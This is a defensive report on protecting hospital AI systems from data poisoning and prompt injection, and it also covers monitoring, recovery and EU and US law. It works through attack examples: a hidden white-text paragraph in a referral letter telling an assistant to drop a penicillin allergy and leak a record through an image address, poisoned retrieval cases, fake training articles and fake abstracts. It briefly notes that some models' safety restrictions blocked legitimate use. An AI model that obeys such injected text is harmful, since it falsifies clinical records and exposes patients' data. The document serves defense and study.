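An attacker can mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. Many medical assistants search a collection of earlier cases or articles and add the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If an attacker plants a false case in that collection, the assistant can work as designed and still reach the wrong answer.

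Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer*, tested this on models that answer questions about chest X-rays with the help of similar X-rays and their reports. The attacker can't see inside the collection but can contribute to it, as staff or an automated feed might. A planted pair has to look relevant enough for the software to retrieve it and be false enough to mislead the model, so the attacker adjusts the image I and the report T to increase

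λ₁ · cos(f(I), g(T)) + λ₂ · log P(false answer | question, I, T).

The functions f and g turn the image and the report into lists of numbers, and the cosine measures how closely the lists match. The second term rises as the false answer becomes more likely, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

Zuo and colleagues scored answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of true findings it catches. On one dataset, contradictory images and reports lowered the score of LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model, from 58.0 to 47.1 out of 100. False reports alone lowered it to 53.7, while with false images alone it was 59.1, slightly above normal. The abstract gives the model's lowest score as 51.4, which conflicts with these results. The 47.1 comes from a setting labelled 35%, apparently the share of entries poisoned. Few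 attackers could replace a third of a hospital's collection, but an attacker targeting one rare disease might need to outnumber only a handful of genuine cases.

Marking retrieved text as untrusted does little here, because the assistant is meant to rely on the text it retrieves. The hospital needs to control who can change the collection, as it does for its training data. It could also limit the assistant's searches to the patient's own record and approved guidelines, although this loses some of the benefit of learning from similar cases. The assistant could also show the doctor which source supports each statement. Screening answers against a knowledge graph can catch some of the remaining false claims.

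### How newer models do

Most of the models in the medical experiments are old by late 2026, and developers now train models to resist injection. The security company Gray Swan runs a recurring public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. Contestants hide instructions in material that an agent reads and try to make it do serious harm. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists leaking private data, destroying data and making payments among the contestants' goals.

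*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker may not need to know which model a hospital uses.

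OpenAI's tests found a much higher failure rate for indirect attacks, like the referral letter, than for direct ones, where the user types the malicious instruction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by an automated attacker. On indirect attacks, the three GPT-5.6 models failed between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time.

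Later models seem to resist injection better still. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

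A low success rate per attempt protects less than it seems to, because an attacker can cheaply send more letters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts the attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.953^100). The gap between 63% and 99% suggests that the model resists some attacks almost every time and others only until the attacker finds the right wording. An attacker outside the hospital also rarely learns whether an attempt worked unless stolen data arrives, which slows the search for that wording.

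### A referral letter meets the controls

An attacker could hide a paragraph in a referral letter by using white type on a white page. The paragraph could contain instructions for the assistant to omit the patient's penicillin allergy from its summary and to add a picture whose web address contains the patient's record. The attacker wants to falsify the summary and steal the record.

The letter first reaches the software that files incoming documents. This software can extract the text from the file and compare it with the text it reads from an image of the page, which shows what a person would see. White type appears only in the extracted text, so the software quarantines the letter. This check takes little computing power and doesn't depend on a model's judgment. An attacker can avoid it by putting the paragraph in ordinary type on page nine, where a busy doctor may never look.

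The next control is a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise injected instructions. If the hospital receives 2,000 outside documents a day and one a month is malicious, a false alarm rate of 1% means 20 false alarms a day, or about 600 for each attack. Staff could review 20 documents a day, but the real rate might be higher because so many medical letters contain instructions. An attacker can also reword the injected instructions to read like a clinical request. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell harmful medical answers from normal ones, and its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would do far better on an even mix, so GPT-4 presumably accepted nearly all the harmful answers as normal.

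Rewording the input can also disrupt an attack that depends on exact phrases. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the prompts, the success rate of prompt-based attacks fell by an average of 33 percentage points on GPT-4o but only 6 on Llama 3.3. Paraphrasing also reduced the success rate of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by 43 points, but by only 10 when the attacker had included paraphrased prompts in the training data. A paraphrase can also change a dose, which would give a hospital another reason to hesitate to use this defense.

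If the letter passes, the software marks it as untrusted before adding it to the prompt, and the operator instructs the model never to follow anything inside the marks. Maiti reports that marking text this way made agents less likely to follow injected instructions, but gives no figures. How well the marks work depends on how well the model has been trained to respect them. Based on the 2026 results, a well-trained model would probably ignore the paragraph in most cases, but a hospital that reads thousands of letters should plan for an attack that succeeds.

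### Controls that work when the model fails

If the model does follow the injected paragraph, least privilege can still limit the damage. It can apply to each of the assistant's tasks as well as to staff accounts, and the assistant should never have more access than the doctor who is asking. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a prompt that requests a list of all patients diagnosed with HIV. If the database itself returns only the current patient's record, even a persuasive prompt can't retrieve the others. In the referral case, at most one record could be stolen.

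Preventing the data from leaving the hospital also stops that theft. The software that displays the summary can refuse to load pictures from outside the hospital or create links to outside sites, and the network can block connections to unknown addresses. Doctors lose little, because a summary of a patient's record rarely needs a picture from the web.

Some tasks require sending information, such as a reply to the clinic. The assistant can draft the reply for a doctor to approve, and the hospital can take the recipient from its own directory instead of the letter. Approval takes time, and someone who approves 60 routine messages a day will soon stop reading them. It therefore makes sense to ask for approval only when data leaves the hospital or the assistant changes a record, and to show the doctor exactly what will be sent and where.

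CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the doctor's request and writes a short program, for example to find the latest letter, summarise it and display the result. A second model reads the letter but has no tools, so it can only return text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any transfer that the hospital's rules don't allow. Instructions in the letter can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives the letter.

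On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-type tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks in which a document determines the next step. If a doctor says "order whatever tests are requested in this letter", the planner can't specify the tests in advance, though a person should probably check that order anyway.

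Other safeguards have interfered more with legitimate use. Clusmann and colleagues had to leave Gemini 1.5 out of their main tests because its safety restrictions prevented its use on radiology images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the model Qwen 2.5-VL refused 7% of requests both with and without attacks, and was still easy to mislead.

None of these designs guarantees that the summary is right. The doctor asked for a summary of the letter, so text from the letter has to reach the screen, and CaMeL would let a false summary through just as it would a true one. The hospital can still stop the injected paragraph from removing the allergy by using one model call to summarise the letter and a separate one to summarise its own notes, so the paragraph and the allergy are never in the same prompt. The software can also copy allergies and current drugs straight from the database to the top of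 every summary, without using a model. The letter could still contain a false history, but that risk also exists when doctors read letters without AI.

### Nine agents at a health care company

Maiti's *Caging the Agents* describes an attempt to build such controls for nine agents in production at a health care technology company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. Maiti is an executive at Commure, which is a health care technology company. The agents could run commands, read files and contact outside services. The abstract, from March 2026, describes a four-layer architecture "developed and deployed" for them, but the details in the paper show that most of it was still only planned.

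| Layer | What it is meant to do | In place by 9 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandbox called gVisor separates each agent's programs from the computer's operating system | Virtual machines with separate user accounts, no sandbox |
| Credentials | A separate program holds the passwords and keys and makes requests on the agent's behalf | Keys in files with restricted permissions |
| Outbound traffic | Each agent can reach only a list of approved addresses | Filtering of web domains and logging of connections |
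| Prompt integrity | Software attaches verified sender details, labels outside text as untrusted and gives the agent five rules | The five rules |

Maiti calls the complete version the "current migration target". The paper also refers to a 90-day deployment, but its dated steps cover only 36 days, from 3 February to 11 March.

Its measured results come from a security audit on the last of those days, which found four serious problems: 12 keys exposed in one agent's startup file, two files of credentials that any program on the machine could read, and an exposed key for a cloud service. Staff fixed all four the same day, using automated procedures. Six of the nine machines had no problem above low severity, but several medium-severity problems on the other machines stayed open. These findings suggest that a hospital should look for exposed credentials before it buys an injection detector.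 But Maiti did not attack the agents before and after the changes, so the paper has no attack success rate.

Maiti's paper matches the planned controls to 11 case studies from a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues tested agents built on the same software. In one case, an agent gave 124 email records to someone with no right to them. Maiti counts nine of the 11 cases as directly mitigated. One other is only partly covered and one is out of scope, so the nine must include a case that needed no defence, in which agents helped each other solve a problem. For two of the other eight, an impersonated owner and a poisoned shared document, the only control listed is prompt integrity. Maiti considers that layer the most brittle because it relies on the model to follow instructions about its input.

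The other three layers don't depend on the model behaving as intended, and they seem to add little overhead. Maiti estimates that the sandbox makes reading files 20% to 40% slower and adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to answer.

However, a fooled agent could send patient data to an attacker through an address on the planned approved list. Some of the agents are allowed to contact the messaging services Slack and Telegram, and anyone can open a Telegram account. To prevent this, the program that holds the credentials would have to check the recipient as well as the service. The program also can't distinguish a request that a doctor wanted from one prompted by text in a letter. Keeping the credentials away from the agent therefore prevents their theft, but a fooled agent can still misuse them through the program.

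An AI agent with remote access to all nine machines carried out the audit. Maiti acknowledges that this makes the agent the most valuable target in the fleet, and limits its permissions and keeps its activity logs where it can't change them. Maiti also suggests replacing it with scanners that are not agents. That seems clearly better for this job, since an ordinary script can find exposed keys and wrong file permissions without treating text in the files as instructions.

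## Output checks, monitoring and recovery

Some attacks will get past the controls on data, training and inputs, so the hospital network also has to check what its models produce. It can screen answers one at a time or look for patterns across thousands of them. If either method reveals an attack, staff have to undo the damage.

### False medical text in a training set

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested an attack and a way to screen the answers it corrupts. They simulated poisoning The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. Most of The Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, a US government index of biomedical papers, but a substantial part comes from web pages that anyone can write.

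Alber and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write fake articles containing harmful medical advice. According to their supplement, 50,000 articles cost less than $100 to generate. They mixed the articles into the training text of models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. People then reviewed passages the models wrote about medical topics, including topics the fake articles had targeted.

The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took about 2,000 articles on vaccines, or one million of 100 billion tokens, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The attack used eight times as many documents as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, but it needs no trigger, so anyone who asks the model about vaccines could get a harmful answer.

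The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. These tests consist mostly of exam questions from all areas of medicine, while the poison covered only a few topics. If 10 of the 1,273 questions in one exam set were about vaccines and poisoning made the model miss three more of them, its score would fall by only 0.24 percentage points. The exams are also multiple choice, whereas the harm appeared in free text. Models this small probably do little better than guessing on such exams, so their scores have little room to fall.

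Three common remedies did not significantly reduce the harm: instructing a poisoned model to follow evidence-based medicine, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. These models had not learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial assistant.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

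Alber and colleagues then built a screen that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes". It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each as a triplet of subject, relationship and object.
2. A smaller model converts the parts of each triplet into lists of numbers and finds the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
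3. The software looks up whether the graph contains the matched triplet. For a negative claim it reverses the result, so "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no link saying that it does.
4. It flags the claims that fail.

The graph, called BIOS, held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets after the team removed synonyms. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its sensitivity), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score follows from these two figures:

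F1 = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 ÷ (0.803 + 0.919) = 85.7%.

These results look better than they are. The supplement also shows that the screen classified 78.1% of passages correctly. Together, the three figures imply roughly these results per 1,000 passages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 715 harmful passages | 657 | 58 |
| 285 harmless passages | 161 | 124 |

The screen therefore flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. Its precision was high only because most of the test passages were harmful. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 of 83.4%.

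Suppose the hospital's assistant writes 10,000 answers and 1% of them are harmful. At the same rates, the screen would catch 92 of the 100 harmful answers and flag about 5,600 harmless ones. The hospital couldn't block every flagged answer, and doctors would soon ignore a warning that was wrong more than 98% of the time. The screen could still help engineers compare two versions of a model. Before installing an update, they could ask the old and new versions the same questions about vaccines and see whether the number of flags rises. They would need to repeat this for many topics, since they wouldn't know which one an attacker had chosen.

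The screen can't detect that a summary omits a penicillin allergy, because there is no false claim to extract. It also can't confirm that a particular patient has diabetes, which a general graph doesn't record, or check a metformin dose, which a triplet linking the drug to diabetes doesn't include. A new treatment may fail the check because the graph is out of date. Because GPT-4 extracts the claims from each answer, the hospital would need a secure arrangement for sending patient data to an outside model, or its own model to do the extraction.

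### Poisoning the graph itself

Software compiled the BIOS knowledge graph from PubMed papers, so false papers could corrupt it. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this kind of attack on a different graph, built from 3,818,528 papers. Researchers use such graphs to rank drugs by their relevance to a disease. The team's program, Scorpius, chose a false link to add and used language models to write an abstract that supported it. With one fake abstract, it moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs tested from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

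A strict filter on suspicious links weakened the attack but also discarded many real links. When GPT-4 was used as a filter, it let through 78.2% of the fake papers even at a strict setting. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers.

Scorpius manipulates rankings, while the screen only looks up whether a link exists. The screen may therefore be easier to fool, because the false link only has to enter the graph. In another Scorpius experiment, simply replacing the drug and disease names in real abstracts caused the graph-building software to record the false link for at least 30% of pairs.

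An attacker could therefore plant a false claim both on the web, for the model to learn, and in a paper, for the graph to include, and the model's false answer would pass the screen. The two layers can fail together because both depend on published text. The hospital could use a fixed, reviewed version of the graph, or accept a link only if several independent papers support it. The second rule would remove many true links about rare diseases and so cause more false alarms.

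### Monitoring disagreement between models

The hospital can't look up the chest X-ray model's urgency scores in a graph, but it can compare them with other models' scores. Abtahi proposes a system named MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), which would run different models on the same case and record where they disagree. For X-rays, it would compare the current model with its two previous versions and other vendors' models.

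Some disagreement is normal. Even expert radiologists disagree in about 3% to 5% of cases, according to Abtahi. The hospital would first measure how often its own models usually disagree, then look for changes in the pattern.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Disagreement jumps for one group of patients | Poisoning aimed at that group |
| Disagreement clusters in time in a way that ordinary drift doesn't explain | Poisoning in a recent batch of data |
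| Disagreement centres on one decision, such as whether pneumonia is present, instead of on difficult cases generally | Poisoning aimed at that decision |
| One vendor's model departs from all the others | A weakness or attack specific to that model |
| Different current models agree with each other but not with older versions | A legitimate change, such as new medical practice |

The pattern is visible only when disagreements are counted separately for each group. Suppose the network takes 30,000 X-rays a month, 300 of them from one small group, and the models normally disagree on 4%. That is 1,200 disagreements overall and 12 in the group. If 30 of the group's patients have pneumonia and a poisoned model starts to miss half of these cases, this adds about 15 disagreements. The overall count rises from 1,200 to 1,215, well within its usual variation of about 34 either way. The group's count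 rises from 12 to 27, when its usual variation is only three or four.

None of these patterns proves an attack. A new scanner at a clinic that mostly serves one group could also cause a jump in disagreement for that group, so investigators would need to check which scanner took the images and who labelled the latest training data. Poison in a public dataset that several vendors use could shift all the current models in the same direction, which would look like a legitimate change. An insider who adds 20 images per training cycle might change each version too little to detect, so the hospital should also keep a much older version for comparison. A backdoor with an artificial trigger would cause no extra disagreement until someone used the trigger.

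Abtahi describes the MEDLEY configurations as theoretical and unvalidated. Nobody has measured their computing costs, the number of alerts they would produce or how well they distinguish poisoning from drift. Hospitals can reasonably try the comparison with their own old models before paying for several vendors' systems.

### Will anyone act on a warning?

People who receive many false alarms tend to start dismissing all of them, which is called alert fatigue. If the system sent radiologists every disagreement in the example above, they would get about 40 a day, nearly all for ordinary reasons. Abtahi suggests training clinicians to look for the patterns instead of investigating individual cases, but leaves open how this would affect alert fatigue. The hospital could also send monthly counts to an analyst. With 50 groups like the one in the example and an alarm at two standard deviations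 above normal, the analyst would get one or two false alarms a month.

Clinicians may also fail to notice wrong advice when there is no alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

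The AI in that experiment was fake, and three wrong suggestions in ten is presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate. Other studies had mixed results. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes doctors wrote with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's text. The trial did not measure whether the doctors would have caught a false statement.

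Human review is therefore more reliable if the reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the model's. This is fairly easy to arrange with the triage model, because a radiologist eventually reads every X-ray. If the reading software hides the urgency score until the radiologist has recorded a finding, each reading becomes an independent check on the model. The hospital can then count, for each patient group, how often the model ranked a collapsed lung as routine, without giving radiologists extra work. The check comes too late for a patient whose X-ray waited at the bottom of the queue, but it could reveal the problem within weeks instead of years.

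Doctors use the records assistant's summaries to avoid reading the whole record, so there is no second reading to compare the summaries with. The hospital would need someone to check a small random sample of them against the original documents.

### From alarm to recovery

If the monthly counts show that the triage model has started to miss pneumonia in one group, staff should first preserve the evidence by copying the model, its training snapshot and the logs. They should then isolate the system by stopping the model from scoring X-rays, halting any retraining and temporarily blocking suspect accounts from adding data. If the problem is a letter containing injected instructions, they should quarantine it and cut off the assistant's access to the tools it misused.

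X-rays will keep arriving, so the hospital needs a replacement for the model. The quickest option is an earlier version, which is safe only if it predates the first poisoned image. If the insider added 20 images per cycle for 13 cycles, the previous version was trained on almost all the poisoned images. Until staff know when the attack began, it may be safer to work without the model and let the referring doctors mark urgent cases. Radiologists need enough staff for this and should practise it in advance, since a hospital that has relied on automatic triage for years may have no working queue without the model.

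Next, investigators use the signed snapshots to identify which batches and accounts supplied the suspect images and which other models were trained on them. The search has to include models the hospital shared with partners and any document collection the assistant retrieves from. Engineers then remove the poisoned data, retrain the model, and test it on the affected group before putting it back into service.

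The hospital also needs to find the patients whose X-rays the model misjudged. If the poisoned model ran for six months, it scored about 1,800 X-rays from the group in the example. A clean model can rescore them, and staff can follow up with the patients whose urgency changes. Radiologists will already have read most of these patients' X-rays, so the main harm would be delay, but a low score may also have influenced some readings. The hospital should tell the patients it may have harmed and warn partners that use the same data, even if the law doesn't require it.

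### Can a model unlearn poison?

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the effects of chosen records from a finished model. Most of these machine unlearning methods were first developed to honour people's requests to delete their data. The developer knows exactly which records to remove for such a request, but investigators may have found only some of the poisoned records after an attack.

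Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested the effect of removing only some of the manipulated training data. They manipulated datasets that included slides of lymph node tissue and ordinary photographs, either by adding a trigger and false labels to some images or by swapping labels between two classes. The harmful effect remained even after they identified 80% of the manipulated images and retrained from scratch without them. With 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images poisoned, finding 80% leaves 100 poisoned images. In Tran and colleagues' test of spectral signatures, 57 leftover images were too few to keep the backdoor working, so the number a hospital can safely miss seems to depend on the attack.

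Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to the identified poison, did better than retraining in some tests. It removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the poisoned images, but it also lowered overall accuracy significantly. It failed completely against the swapped labels, which are closer to what an insider would do by relabeling collapsed lungs as normal.

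*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that several practical unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a relatively large computing budget. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the developer had found all the poison, but its results still varied greatly with the type of attack. One method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy when the number of records to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

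Retraining from a snapshot taken before the attack removes all the poisoned data, including any that detection missed, but it also discards every legitimate image added since the snapshot. For an attack that lasted 13 cycles, that means losing more than three years of data.

A simpler option is to use the access log to find and delete everything the insider uploaded. If one insider hid 250 poisoned images among 1,000 uploads, the hospital can delete all 1,000, which is 0.1% of its archive, without working out which ones are poisoned. This also works only if investigators have found every account the insider used. The hospital retrains the triage model regularly anyway, so unlearning would save little and leave more doubt about whether the poison's effects were gone. Unlearning makes more sense for a large language model that would take months to retrain, but a hospital that bought such a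 model would do better to switch to a clean one.

Deleting data can also trigger an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds poisoned records to the training data, along with camouflage records that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the developer deletes the camouflage records at the attacker's request. A hospital that retrains after a patient's deletion request, or after removing only some suspect images, should therefore repeat its screening and tests before using the new model.

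### Protecting the logs

Recovery depends on logs, but these can become another store of sensitive data. A full log of the records assistant contains doctors' questions, extracts from patients' files and the summaries the assistant wrote. Someone who steals it may not need to break into the records system. The hospital should encrypt the log, limit who can search it and record each search.

The hospital could also keep less data. For each answer, a short entry with the time, the model version, the patient's internal number and the retrieved documents' identifiers would be enough to find the affected patients later. This entry is still personal data, since it shows that someone was a patient, but it reveals much less than the full text. The hospital could delete the full text after a few months and keep the short entries for several years. If Abtahi's estimates of detection times are right,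 a log deleted after 90 days would often be gone before anyone needed it.

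## Governance, legal duties and the limits privacy law puts on detection

How long a hospital may keep those logs, and who may search them, depends on the law as well as security. European and US law require organisations to protect sensitive data from tampering. But most detailed advice on poisoning is voluntary, and Europe's main security rule for AI systems doesn't apply yet.

### What European law requires

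The GDPR covers personal data whether or not an organisation uses AI. Article 5 requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, keep it accurate and secure, and store it no longer than necessary. Article 9 restricts the use of health data and other special categories. Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, including regular tests of whether the measures work.

An insider who relabels a patient's X-ray has altered personal data unlawfully, which counts as a data breach under the GDPR. The hospital must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the insider only adds fabricated images, it is less clear whether this counts as a breach, because no real patient's data has changed.

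Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A hospital that builds a high-risk system and puts it into use under its own name is also a provider.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and biometrics. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The chest X-ray model would probably belong to the second group. If it also triages emergency patients, it might belong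 to both, and the hospital would be safer planning for the earlier date. A records assistant that only summarises may belong to neither, and the GDPR would then be the main source of security duties.

Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new images counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a private clinic could keep retraining an older model on new and possibly poisoned data without the model ever coming under Article 15.

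The European Commission can also limit Article 15's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The EU set the Commission a deadline of 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, although *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives 2028. Systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that their declaration of conformity covers those requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so this option mainly helps makers of other software.

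The final text of the AI Act requires measures against poisoning and adversarial examples, but it doesn't specify which attacks a provider must test, how strong they should be or what attack success rate is acceptable. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance. The Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Abtahi is therefore right that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices, but a reader could wrongly conclude that it doesn't address these attacks at all. Abtahi's source is a European Parliament web page from 2023, a year before the Act became law.

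Article 15 also leaves some doubt about whether it covers insiders. It first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", and a radiology technician with a valid login is arguably neither unauthorised nor a third party. The later sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so the sensible reading is that it covers insiders too.

### What US law requires

The HIPAA Security Rule requires insurers, most care providers and their contractors to analyse risks to electronic health information, control access, record activity and protect the information from improper alteration. These duties cover much of what a hospital needs to defend against an insider, although the rule was not written for AI. A revision proposed in January 2025 would add stricter requirements such as multi-factor login, encryption with few exceptions and yearly penetration tests. The final version is now projected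 for July 2027, so the existing rule still applies.

HIPAA protects identifiable information, not models. Removing patients' identities from training images improves privacy, but once a hospital has done so to HIPAA's standard, the Security Rule, which is the main US security rule for health data, no longer requires anyone to protect those images from tampering.

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act separately requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, and to list the software components in each device. The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what evidence the agency expects. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices goes further and names data poisoning and model evasion among the threats that makers should address. FDA guidance, draft or final, is advisory,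 but a company that ignores it may find it harder to get a device approved.

The FDA can also approve some future updates in advance under a predetermined change control plan. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) recommends that hospitals ask vendors whether a device has such a plan and what it covers. This matters for poisoning because an approved plan may let a vendor retrain the model without a new FDA review.

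The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires non-bank lenders to have a written security programme for customer data, but no comparable federal rule requires private employers to have one for job applications.

| Rule or guidance | Who it applies to | Binding? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 5, 9 and 32 | Organisations handling personal data under EU law | Yes | In force |
| AI Act Article 15, stand-alone systems | Providers of high-risk hiring, credit and biometric systems | Yes | From 2 December 2027 |
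| AI Act Article 15, products | Providers of high-risk AI in medical devices and other products | Yes | From 2 August 2028 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Insurers, most care providers and their contractors | Yes | In force, revision projected for July 2027 |
| Section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices | Yes | In force |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Medical device makers | No | February 2026 |
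| NIST control overlays | Any organisation using AI | Not for private organisations | Planned for 2027 |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guide | Health care organisations | No | June 2026 |

The data security advice from the NSA, CISA and their partners is also voluntary.

### NIST's planned overlays

NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for US federal agencies and optional for most others. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular situation. NIST's January 2026 outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems*, proposes separate overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and AI developers. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project has since been renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), and its page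 still listed no public drafts in October 2026. Earlier documents keep "AI" in their titles, so readers may need to search under both names.

One of the outline's two examples is a system that reads résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and screens out the rest. The employer updates the model after interviews and hires. The table lists five of the 11 controls that the outline describes in detail and adds an illustration of each. NIST identifies the attacks by codes from its taxonomy.

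| Control | Attacks NIST links to it | How it could work in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Data poisoning and tampering with the model | The program that files résumés cannot change past interview results |
| Baseline configuration (CM-2) | Targeted poisoning and tampering with the model | Staff record the approved model, software and data pipeline, so that they can spot an unapproved change |
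| Threat modelling (SA-11(2)) | Data poisoning, adversarial inputs and supply-chain attacks | The developer works out how applicants, recruiters and vendors could each mislead the model |
| Preventing exfiltration (SC-7(10)) | Membership inference, copying the model and other privacy attacks | The employer tests whether repeated queries reveal past applicants' data |
| Real-time monitoring (SI-4(2)) | Copying the model | Software alerts staff to unusual queries |

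The mapping is unfinished. For real-time monitoring, NIST writes that automated tools should identify poisoning and evasion (its term for adversarial inputs against predictive models), but the only code it lists is for copying the model. The overlay is meant for organisations that already have NIST's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. Six of the 11 controls, including threat modelling, are not in that set, so an employer that adopts only the standard set would lack them.

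The hiring example also shows the limits of least privilege. An outsider can submit 250 fake résumés, but the model learns from them only if recruiters interview the applicants and record the results. A recruiter can falsify those results directly, since recording them is part of the job. The employer would need to compare results between recruiters or have a second person confirm them. The outline lists almost 50 other controls that might help, including provenance, input validation and differential privacy, but does not yet explain how to apply them.

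### Who does what inside a hospital

Laws usually make the organisation responsible, so a hospital must decide who acts. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a committee that includes clinical, security and privacy staff. Hospitals with fewer than 200 beds can give the work to an existing committee, while those with more than 500 should have a dedicated one that reports to the board or a board committee.

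The guide also assigns responsibility for incidents. If the triage model starts to miss pneumonia in one group, the chief information security officer is accountable for the security response and the chief medical officer for finding out which patients the errors affected. The security officer and the hospital's top lawyer share responsibility for preserving evidence. Agreeing on this beforehand should keep departments from delaying the response while they argue over whether the problem is an attack or a medical error.

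When security and clinical staff disagree about a tool, the guide rules it out if it poses an unmitigated security risk to patients, whatever its benefits. The same passage then recommends weighing benefits against risks. The second approach is more workable because no known control entirely removes the risk of poisoning.

The hospital also needs an inventory of its AI systems that lists the owner, data, connections and risk tier of each. A hospital can acquire AI without buying it, for example when a vendor adds a feature in a routine update, so the Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to check for new features in software and devices they already own. Otherwise, the hospital might not know that a scanner had begun to send images to a new model.

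| Tier | Typical system | Approval | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
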